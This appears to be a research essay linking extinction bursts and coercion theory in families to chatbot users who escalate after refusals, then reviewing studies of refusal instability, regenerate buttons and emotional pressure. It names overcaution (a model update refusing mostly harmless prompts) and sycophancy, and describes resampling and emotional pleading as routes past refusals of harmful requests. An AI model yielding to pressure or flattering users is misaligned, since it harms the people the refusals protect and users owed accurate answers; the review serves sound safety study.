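Losing a cent is unlikely to upset anyone much, so people pleading for something they badly want could behave differently. Alessandri and Lattal mention that therapists have informally described clients who repeat what used to work, only louder. An average could also hide the messages that matter most. Anselme and Güntürkün note that animals try a wider range of behaviour when a familiar response stops working. A user might similarly try an apology, then a threat, then a long account of not sleeping. The most desperate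 message could be the one that works, even if these messages are no more intense on average than earlier ones.

### When a burst brings the food back

*Shaping the extinction burst* (2026) reports an experiment on what happens when bursts earn a reward. Twenty rats got three pellets of food for every response, and the researchers then stopped the food several times. In one condition, a burst restored the food schedule, and the rats kept producing bursts each time the food stopped. In another, bursts did not restore the schedule and gradually declined.

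This is close to a conversation in which an assistant stops helping, the user has an outburst, and the assistant starts helping again. The rats' reward for bursting was a return to conditions in which an ordinary response worked. Similarly, one furious message might get the user both the drafts and a cooperative assistant for the rest of the evening.

The experiment is good evidence that giving in to outbursts can keep them going, at least in rats. It is weaker evidence that giving in makes them escalate, because *Shaping the extinction burst* reports that the rewarded bursts persisted, not that they grew from one occasion to the next. It also describes bursts as increases in the rate of responding, which in a conversation would mean more messages rather than angrier ones. The rats had also earned a generous reward with every response, and bursts seem most likely after that kind of history.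 An assistant that had given in only occasionally might have fewer bursts to reward.

The rats had time they would otherwise have spent eating whenever the food stopped, yet the bursts faded when they brought no food. Spare time alone does not easily explain this. Amsel's theory fits better, since rats that got food back after a frustrating interruption could have learned to respond harder when frustrated. The rats may also simply have learned which interruptions they could end by responding more. *Shaping the extinction burst* favours a learning-based explanation of this general kind, in which bursts depend on past rewards and on telling one situation from another.

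The habit did not carry over to a new form of response, and the rats did not burst when the food stopped for that response too. *Shaping the extinction burst* suggests that their earlier experience of extinction had prevented a burst, and that therapists might be able to use this effect. If people were similar, a user who had learned to answer refusals with a flood of typed messages might not start shouting after switching to voice. But people can also put what they have learned into words, so a user who concluded that getting angry works could apply this to typing, talking or a different chatbot.

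The students in Lille may have learned something like the opposite of a burst. The five whose required force had come down in steps had repeatedly stopped earning points until they pressed more softly. When the points stopped for good, these students made a smaller share of hard presses and a larger share of very soft ones than the students who had trained at the lower range throughout. Both differences were statistically significant, even with only five people in each group. Alessandri and Lattal suggest that a missing point had become a signal to press more softly. Similarly, a user who had found that calmer messages got better answers might respond to the next refusal by calming down.

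## Parents and partners who give in: escalation between people

Outside the laboratory, the one who withholds a reward is usually another person, who may get tired of doing so. *The elimination of tantrum behavior by extinction procedures* (Williams, 1959) describes a 21-month-old boy who screamed if an adult left his bedroom before he was asleep. His parents and an aunt took turns putting him to bed, and each had to wait there for between half an hour and two hours. If they read while they waited, he cried until they put the book down.

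St. Cloud State University's *Behavioral Principles* (2017), a set of teaching notes, summarizes what happened next. The adults began to say a relaxed goodnight, close the door and stay out. The boy screamed for 45 minutes the first time, but by the tenth he did not even whimper. Some time later he screamed after his aunt had put him to bed, and she went back in and stayed until he slept. The family then had to start again. This time the tantrums stopped by the ninth occasion, and the family reported no more of them at bedtime for the next two years.

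One boy can't show how most children would react, but he is unlikely to have outgrown his tantrums twice, each time just after the adults stopped coming back. It is less clear how much the aunt contributed to the relapse. The boy was already screaming when she went in, so her return did not cause that evening's outburst. Behaviour that has died out often reappears for a while without any new reward (spontaneous recovery), so the screaming might have faded again if she had stayed outside.

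The case is also weak evidence about unpredictable rewards, because screaming had worked almost every time before the treatment. The aunt's lapse doesn't seem to have made the habit much harder to break, since the second round of treatment took about as long as the first. But the case suggests that one lapse can undo most of a treatment's progress, because the family had to repeat nearly all of it.

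### What the parent gets out of it

The boy's screaming stopped when an adult came back, which rewarded the adult for coming back. Psychologist Gerald Patterson and colleagues at the Oregon Social Learning Center based coercion theory on this two-way process. They developed the theory by recording family interactions moment by moment.

Hyde, Trentacosta and Bezek (2025), in *Annual Research Review*, illustrate this pattern with a trip to the supermarket. A child demands candy, the parent refuses, and the child throws a tantrum in front of the other shoppers. Embarrassed and frustrated, the parent buys the candy, and the tantrum ends. Getting the candy makes the child more likely to throw a tantrum after the next refusal, and the end of the tantrum makes the parent more likely to give in to another one. Hyde and colleagues stress that neither of them has to plan or want this.

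On another day the parent might shout and the child might back down, which rewards the parent for shouting. Either can win by going further than the other, so both have a reason to escalate before giving up. Hyde and colleagues describe parents who end up both harsh and inconsistent, because harshness works briefly, until the child learns to ignore it or to escalate.

How intense a child's tantrums become depends on which ones the parent gives in to. Suppose the tantrums range from 3 to 7 on a ten-point scale, and the parent gives the child candy only when they reach 6. The child learns that stronger tantrums bring candy, so more of them reach 6 or 7, and a few reach 8. If the parent's limit stays at 6, the escalation should level off, because an 8 earns no more candy than a 6. But if the parent resolves to be firmer after each time they give in, and the limit rises to 7 and then 8, the child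 has to keep escalating to get candy.

The mother in Skinner's example raised her limit as she got used to the noise. Coercion theory adds that a parent may also raise it by learning to fight back. According to the encyclopedia entry *Coercion Theory*, the expected result is aggression that becomes more varied and intense as the cycle repeats.

### Whether children and couples repeat what worked

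Parents who give in more tend to report more difficult behavior in their children. Balkanyi-Nehora and Jedwab (2025), in *Parental Self-Efficacy and Child Externalizing and Internalizing Problems during Wartime*, surveyed 226 Israeli mothers in early 2024. They asked, for example, whether a mother let her child do things she opposed just to get some quiet. Agreement with such statements correlated at 0.38 with problems like disobedience and aggression. But power struggles, such as wanting to show the child who is boss, correlated just as strongly with those problems. The mothers rated both themselves and their children, so a mother having a bad month might have described both more negatively.

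Gardner (1989), in *Inconsistent parenting*, watched families at home and recorded whether mothers followed through on their demands during conflicts. Mothers of preschoolers with conduct problems followed through in a smaller share of conflicts than other mothers. Their inconsistency could have caused the conduct problems, or the children's behavior could have worn them out.

A more direct test is whether children favour the tactics that have worked for them. Snyder and Patterson (1995), in *Individual differences in social aggression*, studied ten aggressive and ten nonaggressive boys with their mothers, for ten hours each. They measured how often each mother ended a conflict after each of her son's tactics, and compared this with the tactics he chose in a later period. The boys tended to choose tactics that had worked relatively well before, and the mothers showed a similar pattern with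 their sons.

The prediction comes from the matching law, which holds that people divide their behaviour among the options roughly in proportion to the rewards each brings. Suppose whining ends 30% of the conflicts in which a boy tries it, and calm talk ends 10%. He should then whine about three times as often as he talks calmly. If calm talk also worked 30% of the time, he should use the two equally, even though whining worked as often as before. For chatbots, this implies that the success rate of desperate pleas matters less than the gap between it and the success rate of calm requests.

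The data from the 20 families support the idea that children learn from what ends a conflict, and the order of the measurements strengthens that evidence. A stable cause, such as a boy's temper, could still explain both measurements. But Behaviorist Book Club also summarizes a 1986 study which found that conflict continued because the child could not predict the mother's reaction, and that how often she gave in did not matter by itself. If so, an assistant's inconsistency could provoke users even if it never taught them that distress works.

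### Teenage couples, five seconds at a time

In *Does Coercive Process Play a Role in Teen Dating Violence?*, Mitnick, Slep and colleagues (2026) tested coercion theory on 209 couples aged 14 to 18 from in and around New York City. All the couples had been together for at least three months, and at least one partner in each had reported a recent conflict. The couples spent about an hour on filmed tasks. In the main one, they talked for 20 minutes about the problems each partner most wanted the other to change.

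Coders who did not know the hypotheses assigned each person's behaviour to one of seven categories every five seconds. The researchers then grouped these categories into hostile and not hostile. They counted an escalation when someone turned hostile, and a reward when the partner stopped being hostile in the next five seconds. Each person's score measured how much more likely the partner was to back down after an escalation than at other times. The researchers would have preferred to count the end of the argument as the reward, as Patterson had, but many arguments never ended.

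Both partners also filled in questionnaires about aggression over the previous year. The main hypothesis was that people whose partners backed down in response to their hostility would be more aggressive in the relationship. The other two hypotheses, which came from earlier research, were that more aggressive people would be hostile for more of the discussion and would be more likely to answer hostility in kind.

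| Measure during the discussions | Correlation with psychological aggression | Correlation with physical aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Partner backs down after hostility | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Share of hostile behaviour | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Answering hostility with hostility | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The results only weakly supported the first two hypotheses. The reward score accounted for 1.7% of the differences in psychological aggression and 2.5% in physical aggression, and neither figure differed significantly from zero. The score accounted for these differences about as well as simply measuring how hostile someone was.

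The null result for answering in kind helps test another explanation, that angry couples might trade insults without rewarding each other. If trading insults were the real problem, it should have predicted aggression. Capaldi and colleagues had found that it did in slightly older couples, but a 2019 study by Ha and colleagues of couples closer in age to these had not.

Mitnick and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot establish cause, since they measured everything during one visit. The violence had also happened before the discussions, so a teenager whose partner had hit them may have backed down quickly out of fear. That would produce the same correlation even if the aggressor had learned nothing. The measure could also miss partners who gave in without first being hostile. A partner who stayed calm and said "fine, do what you want" would not count as backing down.

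The study also doesn't show that hostility became more intense, because it counted a contemptuous sigh and a furious insult the same if it coded both as hostile. Behaviour analysts often have this problem. In *Episodic Severity*, LaVigna and Willis (2005) distinguish the severity of a single outburst from the number of outbursts, and report that no study in their field had systematically tested ways of reducing severity. In one of their examples, therapists taught a child other ways to communicate, and the child's tantrums fell from 18 a week to 3.6 but still lasted about 15 minutes on average. A habit might likewise become more common without becoming more severe.

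### Distress as a call for help

Coercion theory is easiest to apply when the parent has a good reason to refuse, as with the candy. Attachment theory, founded by the psychiatrist John Bowlby, starts with a child who is afraid or upset and needs an adult. On this view, the child cries harder because nobody answered a quieter signal. Parents often hear similar advice. Zero to Three, an American early-childhood organization, tells them that most children intensify their reactions until someone acknowledges their feelings. Parenting SA, a South Australian government service, calls a tantrum a call for help and warns that ignoring it can frighten the child.

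Attachment theory and learning theory overlap. Bosmans, Van Vlierberghe and colleagues (2022), in *A Learning Theory Approach to Attachment Theory*, explain insecure attachment partly through intermittent reinforcement. When a parent is only sometimes available, a child is more likely to get help by signaling need more strongly. Because the help comes unpredictably, the strong signals become frequent and hard to extinguish. They also provoke rejection, which frustrates the child and makes the next signal more hostile.

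Both accounts therefore predict escalation when a parent responds inconsistently, but they suggest different remedies. Coercion theory implies that the parent should stop rewarding outbursts, while attachment theory implies that the parent should respond reliably to the child's needs, so that the child can get help without an outburst.

Bosmans and colleagues also describe how children whose parents consistently ignore or reject them may learn to hide their distress. Counting tantrums can't distinguish a child who has settled from one who has stopped asking for help. According to the teaching notes on Williams's case, there were no harmful after-effects, but the record would look the same if the boy had only become quiet. Similarly, a user who stops mentioning sleepless nights to a chatbot may not be sleeping any better.

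Distress sometimes rises without being rewarded. *Crying babies* (Epstein, 2012) discusses an exam question in which a caregiver slaps a crying baby, the baby cries louder, and the caregiver slaps it again. The baby probably cries louder because the slaps hurt, but many of Epstein's students concluded that the slaps were rewarding the crying. One of the better answers proposed a thought experiment in which the slaps come at the same rate whatever the baby is doing. If the baby cries just as much, the slaps are provoking the crying rather than rewarding it.

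A similar comparison could show whether chatbot users escalate because they have learned that distress brings help or because they are reacting to the refusals. Researchers could give two groups the same number of refusals and the same amount of help, but have the help follow distress in only one group. If distress increased equally in both groups, learning from the help would be a poor explanation for the increase.

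Epstein raises the same doubt about a real case from 1975. A mother left her eight-month-old son in a playpen until he had been quiet for a set time, which she raised from one minute to 45 minutes over two weeks. His crying when she first put him down fell from 25 minutes to a minute or less. The case report presented this as the extinction of a learned habit, but the boy still cried every time she put him there. Epstein thinks he was probably reacting to the separation.

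Parents can also reduce tantrums by changing what leads to them. *Reducing bedtime tantrums* (1989) reports a trial with 36 young children. Some parents ignored tantrums under a graduated plan. Others moved bedtime to when the child naturally fell asleep and did several enjoyable activities with the child beforehand. Both groups improved more than an untreated group. So when ignoring a tantrum works, that doesn't prove that attention was its only cause or that ignoring it is the only remedy.

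A parent may be able to comfort a child and still refuse the candy. *Kind Extinction* argues that comfort need not reward a tantrum if the child wanted something other than attention. This would have been difficult with the boy at bedtime, because he was screaming for an adult's company. It is easier with the user who wants messages to a former partner, since an assistant can be sympathetic without writing them. But if the user mainly wants company, the sympathy might be the reward.

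### Influence in both directions

Parents' behaviour also depends on their children. Hyde and colleagues note that irritable babies who are hard to soothe can exhaust their parents and make them harsher and less consistent. A link between giving in and later outbursts might therefore begin with the child.

te Brinke, Deković and colleagues (2016), in *Bidirectional Effects between Parenting and Aggressive Child Behavior*, followed 267 Dutch children aged 8 to 12 with high levels of aggression for about a year and a half. Some received training in managing anger, some received it along with training for their parents, and 77 received neither. Among those 77, changes in aggression and in how the children saw their mothers' parenting were unrelated. In the trained groups, children who became less aggressive also tended to see their mothers as more positive and less prone to overreact.

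This cautions against assuming that parents and children always drive each other's behaviour, but it does not test coercion theory closely, because the questionnaires covered praise and overreaction rather than giving in. te Brinke and colleagues also mention a closer test by Burke and colleagues. Among boys aged 7 to 17 at a clinic, timid discipline and defiance influenced each other over time. For other aspects of parenting, such as supervision, the evidence suggested that the influence ran more from the boys to their parents.

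### A chatbot has no nerves to wear down

A chatbot feels no relief when a user calms down, so the half of the cycle that teaches a parent to give in is missing during a conversation. A parent who has endured ten tantrums this week may give in to the eleventh sooner to get some peace. A chatbot whose model has not changed doesn't get worn down like this from one evening to the next.

The assistant also normally stays polite, so the reward Mitnick and colleagues measured, getting the other person to stop shouting, has no obvious counterpart here. The user can still get what the assistant refused. In this respect the supermarket is a better comparison than the couples' arguments, although the assistant, unlike a parent, doesn't get embarrassed.

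If upset users prefer a yes, training on the replies users prefer could still reinforce giving in, as relief does for a parent. This is an analogy, since studies of families can't show what happens when companies train models. Unlike a parent who gives in and becomes softer with one child, a retrained model could become softer with millions of users, including many who never pleaded with it.

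## Refusals that change when the same request is sent again

Even if repeated requests don't wear a chatbot down, its answer can still change by chance. Generating a new answer to the same prompt, known as resampling, involves new random choices, some of which may lead to help instead of a refusal. Asking again gains users little if this is rare, but if it happens now and then, it rewards them unpredictably, even though nobody designed it to.

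### Twenty answers to each request

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how often refusals change when the same request is sent again. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two standard test collections to each of four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. These models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Each model received every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. The five attempts at each temperature differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the software's random choices. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help with warnings, or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% of the requests to Gemma and for 26% to 28% of the requests to the other three models.

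Some of these requests got a single odd answer and others got a real mixture, so Larsen also calculated a stability index for each request:

*S* = (number of answers with the most common label) / 20.

A request with 14 refusals, four partial answers and two full ones scores 0.70. Larsen called a request unstable if it scored below 0.8, as 7% to 12% of requests did, depending on the model. The index measures consistency rather than safety, since a model that complied all 20 times would score 1.

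Answers generally varied more at higher temperatures. The table shows the percentage of requests whose label changed among the five answers at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

The labels should never have changed at a temperature of zero. Larsen suspects that tiny differences in how graphics chips round numbers caused the changes. At this setting, Qwen 2.5 produced five identical texts for 18% of requests, compared with 73% for Llama.

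Some of the changes came from the judge rather than the models. Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same text five times for 154 requests, but in nine of those cases the judge didn't give all five copies the same label. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the answers from two of the models and agreed with the first on 89% of them. When Larsen counted only the answers on which both judges agreed, the share of requests with a changed label fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This stricter count may also have removed some real changes, because judges disagree about borderline answers.

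Many of the changes were between a refusal and partial help. If partial help counts as a refusal, the average across the four models falls from 24.9% to 11.4%, so roughly one request in nine got full help on some attempts but not on others. Users might find partial help rewarding too, and if it counts as compliance, the average is 17.8%.

### Copyright and self-harm

Stability varied widely by topic. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, and the 112 about copyright, such as requests for a protected passage of text, were by far the least stable. Their average index was 0.568, and 89% of them counted as unstable. Requests about misinformation averaged 0.822 and requests about hacking 0.862. The 15 requests about self-harm were the most stable, at 0.990, so only about one answer in a hundred differed from the usual answer to the same request.

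Larsen's explanation is that safety training gives models clear guidance about self-harm, while it is less obvious whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful at all. If that is right, the least predictable refusals may not be the most important for this argument, because someone who can't get a song's lyrics is likely to be annoyed but probably not desperate.

The messages to a former partner might fall in between. Whether they would do harm depends on the two people's circumstances, so a model could easily treat the request as borderline. Larsen reports no figure for unwanted contact. In an exploratory analysis, responses to requests with several sentences were somewhat less stable than responses to short ones, and the same might be true of responses to a long, unhappy message.

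The category figures are rough. None of the 15 self-harm requests was unstable, but a sample that small would contain no unstable requests about one time in 20 even if 18% of all such requests were unstable. Larsen also doesn't say which model the figures describe. By these figures, about 132 copyright, misinformation and hacking requests were unstable, but the highest total reported for any model is about 125. Some requests may have been counted in more than one category.

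Research on suicide-related questions gives some support to the idea that chatbots respond more consistently in clear cases. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes an experiment in which McBain and colleagues asked three older chatbots each of 30 questions 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude answered the very-low-risk questions every time, and all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones.

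However, tests like these may not match what users see. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* compares the apps people use with the interfaces companies offer software developers. The chatbots directly answered very-high-risk questions 24.8% of the time through the developer interfaces and 4.6% of the time in the apps. Larsen ran the models without an app or a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), so a finished product built on them might refuse more consistently.

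### Larger and newer models

Larger commercial models seem more consistent, at least on requests they clearly ought to refuse. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on questions about designing proteins. They sent each model 15 requests that any well-behaved model should decline, five times each. Seven models refused all 75 times: four versions of Claude, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 72 times. Qwen3 Next 80B refused 36 times, but this total doesn't show whether its responses to the same request varied or it consistently refused about half of the requests.

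Weidener and colleagues got better evidence about chance by comparing Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 on 141 other prompts, many of them legitimate research questions. In 703 paired attempts, the two versions differed on whether to refuse only six times. If just 5% of the prompts had been coin flips for both versions, they should have differed about 18 times. Nearly all the prompts must therefore have had a chance of refusal close to zero or one.

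A content filter may explain part of this consistency. All of Claude's refusals on the 15 clear-cut requests came from a filter in Anthropic's service, and a filter can work without randomness.

The next update changed far more answers than chance did. Opus 4.7 refused in 112 paired attempts where Opus 4.6 had not, and the reverse happened once. Most of the newly refused prompts were harmless. A researcher who had relied on the older version would face the kind of sudden change that seems most likely to trigger an outburst.

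Commercial models can be less consistent. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked two image models to make computer-generated faces look, for instance, Hispanic and gay, and repeated each request five times. OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini sometimes refused and sometimes complied with the same request. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was more consistent, mostly because it almost never refused.

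In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) measured something close to resampling by sending 300 requests in three wordings each. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 behaved consistently across the wordings 87% to 89% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2. Gondil also found almost no requests that a model refused 40% to 60% of the time, and concluded that true ambiguity is rare. But with three answers per request, the refusal rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the design kept that range empty.

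*BLINDSPOT* (2026) reports how often models that had refused a dangerous request complied later in the same task. The rate was at most 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, but 47% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates combine chance with the effect of continued pressure, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed.

Random reversals therefore look like a problem mainly for smaller models and borderline requests. All these tests predate the strongest models of late 2026.

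### A button with a fixed chance of success

Some chatbots have a regenerate button, which requests a new answer without adding anything to the conversation. The input stays the same, so each click should have the same chance of success, *p*, as long as the company doesn't change the model or its settings. The button then rewards clicking on a random-ratio schedule, like the simulated slot machine in the gambling experiment.

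The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the average number of attempts needed, *m*, is 1/*p*. Everyone makes one attempt, and the share who fail, 1 − *p*, need another *m* attempts on average. So *m* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*m*, which gives *m* = 1/*p*.

If *p* is 0.05, a user needs 20 attempts on average, but a few very long runs pull that average up. Half of users would succeed within 14 attempts, and 64% within 20.

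These formulas assume that one attempt doesn't affect the next. Broadwater (2026) makes the same assumption when estimating how often models fail in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, but warns that it is only an approximation. For example, conditions on a company's servers could affect several answers at once. The formulas also don't fit a user who writes a new message each time, because every message changes the input and may change *p*.

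The value of *p* varies greatly between requests. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen 2.5 7B, with a basic safety instruction, received 313 harmful prompts 25 times each. It gave 46 unsafe answers out of 7,825, or 0.6%. If every prompt had carried that chance, about 43 prompts should have produced at least one unsafe answer. Instead, all 46 came from six prompts, which drew unsafe answers about 31% of the time on average. Without the safety instruction, the model gave 485 unsafe answers, which came from 57 prompts.

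Most combinations of model and request never seem to produce compliance, even when the request is sent repeatedly, but the few that do may produce it quite often. Among the combinations in Larsen's study that produced full compliance at least once, the median expected number of attempts was two. The model granted many of these requests about as often as it refused them, or more often.

For some requests, *p* may be exactly zero. A filter can block a request whatever the model writes, and software that always picks the most likely token will repeat the same refusal if its calculations come out the same each time. But no number of refusals in a row can prove that *p* is zero. A prompt with an 11% chance of success still has about a 1 in 20 chance of failing 25 times in a row. Broadwater likewise found, for all four models, including GPT-4o, that fewer requests had a perfect record after up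 to 100 attempts each than after three.

A user who understood this should get discouraged sooner than a gambler. If half of all requests never succeed and the other half succeed on 20% of attempts, the first attempt has a 10% chance of working. After ten refusals, the request is probably in the half that never succeeds, and the next attempt has only about a 2% chance. A slot machine known to pay out on 10% of plays would still have a 10% chance of paying out after ten losses.

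### When distress gets the credit by accident

A reward can strengthen a behaviour that did nothing to produce it, if the two happen close together. Psychologists call this adventitious reinforcement. In 1948, Skinner reported that pigeons fed at regular intervals, regardless of what they did, often began to repeat a movement such as turning in circles. He thought each bird was repeating whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived. Later researchers disputed this, partly because pigeons make some of these movements anyway when they expect food.

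Users who get upset when a chatbot refuses could make a similar mistake. Suppose 1,000 users each send a request that has a 5% chance of success on every attempt, however they word it. They all start calmly, become upset after the first refusal and give up after 20 attempts. About 50 succeed with their first, calm message, and about 590 more succeed later with an upset one. Upset messages therefore come just before 92% of the successes, even though being upset has no effect on the outcome.

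The same users also see distress fail most of the time. If they chose between calm and upset messages by comparing success rates, as the matching law predicts, they would have no reason to prefer distress. But one person sends far too few messages to make that comparison reliably. Even if distress doubled the chance of success from 5% to 10%, a researcher would need about 430 messages of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. People who always become upset after one refusal also never find out how well calm persistence would work.

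Random refusals could also keep users escalating, because the assistant may refuse a message that worked a month earlier. If a user starts each conversation at the level of distress that worked last time and becomes a little more upset after each refusal, the starting level can rise from one conversation to the next but never fall. This can happen even if the assistant hasn't become stricter and distress has never made it more likely to give in.

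Real users would probably depart from this pattern because they calm down between conversations, forget what they wrote, and sometimes succeed with a calm message about something else. Random answers could produce escalation in the way described, but we do not yet know whether they do.

The regenerate button could have the opposite effect. A user who clicks it and gets the drafts will most likely credit the click, since it came just before them. Clicking also takes less effort than describing three sleepless nights. If both are equally likely to work, people should come to prefer the button, and users of an assistant with unstable refusals might click a lot and express very little distress. They could still feel worse with each refusal, but the conversation would contain no sign of it.

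A company could test this by hiding the button from a random group of users. If the button makes distress unnecessary, the users without it should write more upset messages after a refusal. If they only write more messages or leave sooner, the button mostly affects persistence.

### Whether chatbots work like slot machines

The claim that chatbots hook people the way slot machines do covers much more than refusals. Shen and Yoon made it in a 2025 study of eight chatbot interfaces, including ChatGPT, Claude, Character.AI and Replika. According to the summary in Iyer's *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* (2025), they thought four features could encourage addiction: unpredictable answers, text that appears gradually, notifications, and empathetic or agreeable replies. They argued that users can't tell whether they will like the next answer, and that this kind of uncertainty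 tends to release more dopamine, as it does in gambling.

Shen and Yoon based this on the interfaces and on earlier research on addiction. They did not measure whether people used a chatbot more when its answers were less predictable. The uncertainty they described is also milder than uncertainty about whether a chatbot will refuse, because a disappointing answer may still be somewhat useful.

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang, Yoon and two colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own addictive use of chatbots. They describe the main attraction as being able to get exactly what one wants with very little effort, which they call the AI Genie phenomenon. Some users spent their days in fictional worlds, others became attached to a chatbot as a companion, and a smaller group could not stop asking chatbots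 questions.

This description fits a reward that comes every time better than an unpredictable one. Shen and colleagues list nine design features that users blamed for their habit, and unpredictable answers are not among them. The researchers could identify both a type of addiction and at least one of these features in 93 accounts. Of those, 32 mentioned customization, 27 the limitless range of what a chatbot can do, and 18 its agreeableness. The researchers also describe chatbots' constant positivity as predictable. The earlier study had guided their search for design features, so they had reason to look for unpredictability, but their discussion connects only agreeable replies and instant answers with that study's findings.

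One user comes close to the slot machine idea, saying that AI search had damaged their attention more than any social media platform because no other source offered such a variety of new responses. But variety doesn't require uncertainty about success, since a restaurant with a long menu offers variety even if customers always get what they order.

The Reddit accounts can't rule out an effect of unpredictability. A payout schedule can affect gamblers who don't understand it, and unpredictable answers may affect chatbot users who don't notice that they are unpredictable. People who post about addiction are also an unusual group, and Shen and colleagues collected at most three of the most popular comments on each post. The study gives good reason to doubt that unpredictable answers are the main attraction, but only an experiment that varied predictability could show whether they contribute.

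The few accounts that mention restrictions don't describe pleading. One user, frustrated with Character.AI's filter, moved to a chatbot without one. Another, with a technical background, spent a lot of time studying how to get around ChatGPT's safeguards. Shen and colleagues also found little sign that people needed ever longer sessions to get the same effect. Instead, users tended to open more conversations or rely on chatbots for more kinds of tasks and support.

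If these users are used to getting whatever they ask for, they are more like the rats that got food for every response, so the research on occasional rewards may be a poor guide to how they would react to a refusal.

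## Emotional pressure added to a refused request

If a chatbot's answers change only by chance, a calm user who keeps asking should succeed as often as a desperate one. Distress would be more useful than calm repetition if it made the chatbot more likely to agree.

Wang, Zou and Wu (*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, 2026) tested the effect of emotional pressure by sending 296 harmful requests, with and without it, to three Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters. The pressure was a short passage in which the user praised the assistant, appealed for trust, claimed to depend on it or expressed disappointment. They paired each request with one of these four passages and never varied the pairing. Another AI model judged the answers and counted any usable help as compliance, even if it came with a warning.

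### Pressure worked only after sycophantic training

Wang and colleagues started with base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. These models refused more often under pressure. The increase was small in the two larger models, but refusals in the smallest rose from 41.9% to 65.2%. Some of that rise may reflect clearer writing, because the researchers counted repetitive or unclear answers as neither refusals nor compliance, and a small base model may produce many of those.

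The researchers then trained the models to be sycophantic, meaning excessively flattering and agreeable, using 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary examples of following instructions. The table shows how often each model refused before this training, after it, and after a modified version of the training designed to limit the sycophancy it learned.

| Model | Training | Refused plain requests | Refused under pressure |
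|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | None | 41.9% | 65.2% |
| 2B | Sycophantic | 41.9% | 57.4% |
| 2B | Modified | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| 9B | None | 87.2% | 90.9% |
| 9B | Sycophantic | 78.4% | 65.5% |
| 9B | Modified | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| 35B | None | 88.9% | 91.9% |
| 35B | Sycophantic | 80.4% | 64.2% |
| 35B | Modified | 85.8% | 90.5% |

After sycophantic training, emotional pressure lowered the refusal rate by about 13 percentage points in the 9B model and 16 in the 35B model. The 2B model still refused more often under pressure than without it, but by a smaller margin than before the training.

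This experiment's closest equivalent to giving in is a model refusing a plain request but helping when emotional pressure is added. The sycophantic and modified versions of the largest model refused the same 235 plain requests. Under pressure, the sycophantic version helped with at least 54 of them (23%), and the modified version helped with none of those 54. The software always picked the most likely token, so random sampling doesn't explain the difference.

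This supports the idea that training could give a chatbot something like a worn-down parent's tendency to give in. But Wang and colleagues deliberately chose sycophantic answers, whereas companies train on replies people prefer, only some of which are sycophantic.

Training a model to be warm may be enough to make it less accurate, especially when users are sad. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models, including GPT-4o, to answer in a warmer style, then asked them questions with known answers. The warm versions' error rates were 6.8 percentage points higher than the originals' on plain questions and 11.9 points higher when the user also expressed sadness. Anger did not significantly change the gap.

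The warm versions refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, but the researchers tested those requests without the sad statements they had added to the factual questions. In Wang and colleagues' largest model, sycophantic training lowered refusals by 8 points on plain requests and 28 points under pressure. A company that tested refusals only with plain requests could therefore miss most of the drop.

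### Limiting what the model learns

The modified training relies on a feature, which is a pattern in a model's internal activity. The researchers had each model write a sycophantic and an independent answer to each of 1,400 requests, and found the feature that differed most between the two sets. They then trained the model on the same sycophantic answers as before, but added this feature to its activity during training. The added feature already supplied some of the sycophancy, so training changed the model's parameters less to produce it. Once the researchers stopped adding the feature after training, the model was less sycophantic than one trained the ordinary way. In a simplified version of their mathematics, adding an amount *β* reduces what the model learns by *wβ*/(*w* + *ρ*), where *w* is how strongly training pushes the model to match the examples and *ρ* is how strongly the model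 resists change. If *ρ* is zero, the model learns exactly *β* less.

Under pressure, the modified 35B model refused 268 of the 296 requests, compared with 190 for the sycophantic version and 272 for the base model. It avoided about 95% of the drop in refusals. Wang and colleagues call this recovery, although they did not repair a model that had already become sycophantic. The 9B model avoided just over half of its drop, and the 2B model refused more often than it had before any training.

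Reducing sycophancy did not reliably make the models refuse more plain requests. In one comparison, a small amount of the added feature cut the 2B model's rate of sycophantic answers by 43 percentage points, but its refusal rate for harmful requests also fell by 7 points. In the 35B model, sycophancy fell by more than 53 points and refusals rose by less than 2. Wang and colleagues point out that resisting flattery differs from recognizing harm. A plain request puts no pressure on the assistant to please the user, so a less sycophantic model has no such pressure to resist. It may still fail to recognize the harm, which the experiment did not measure separately.

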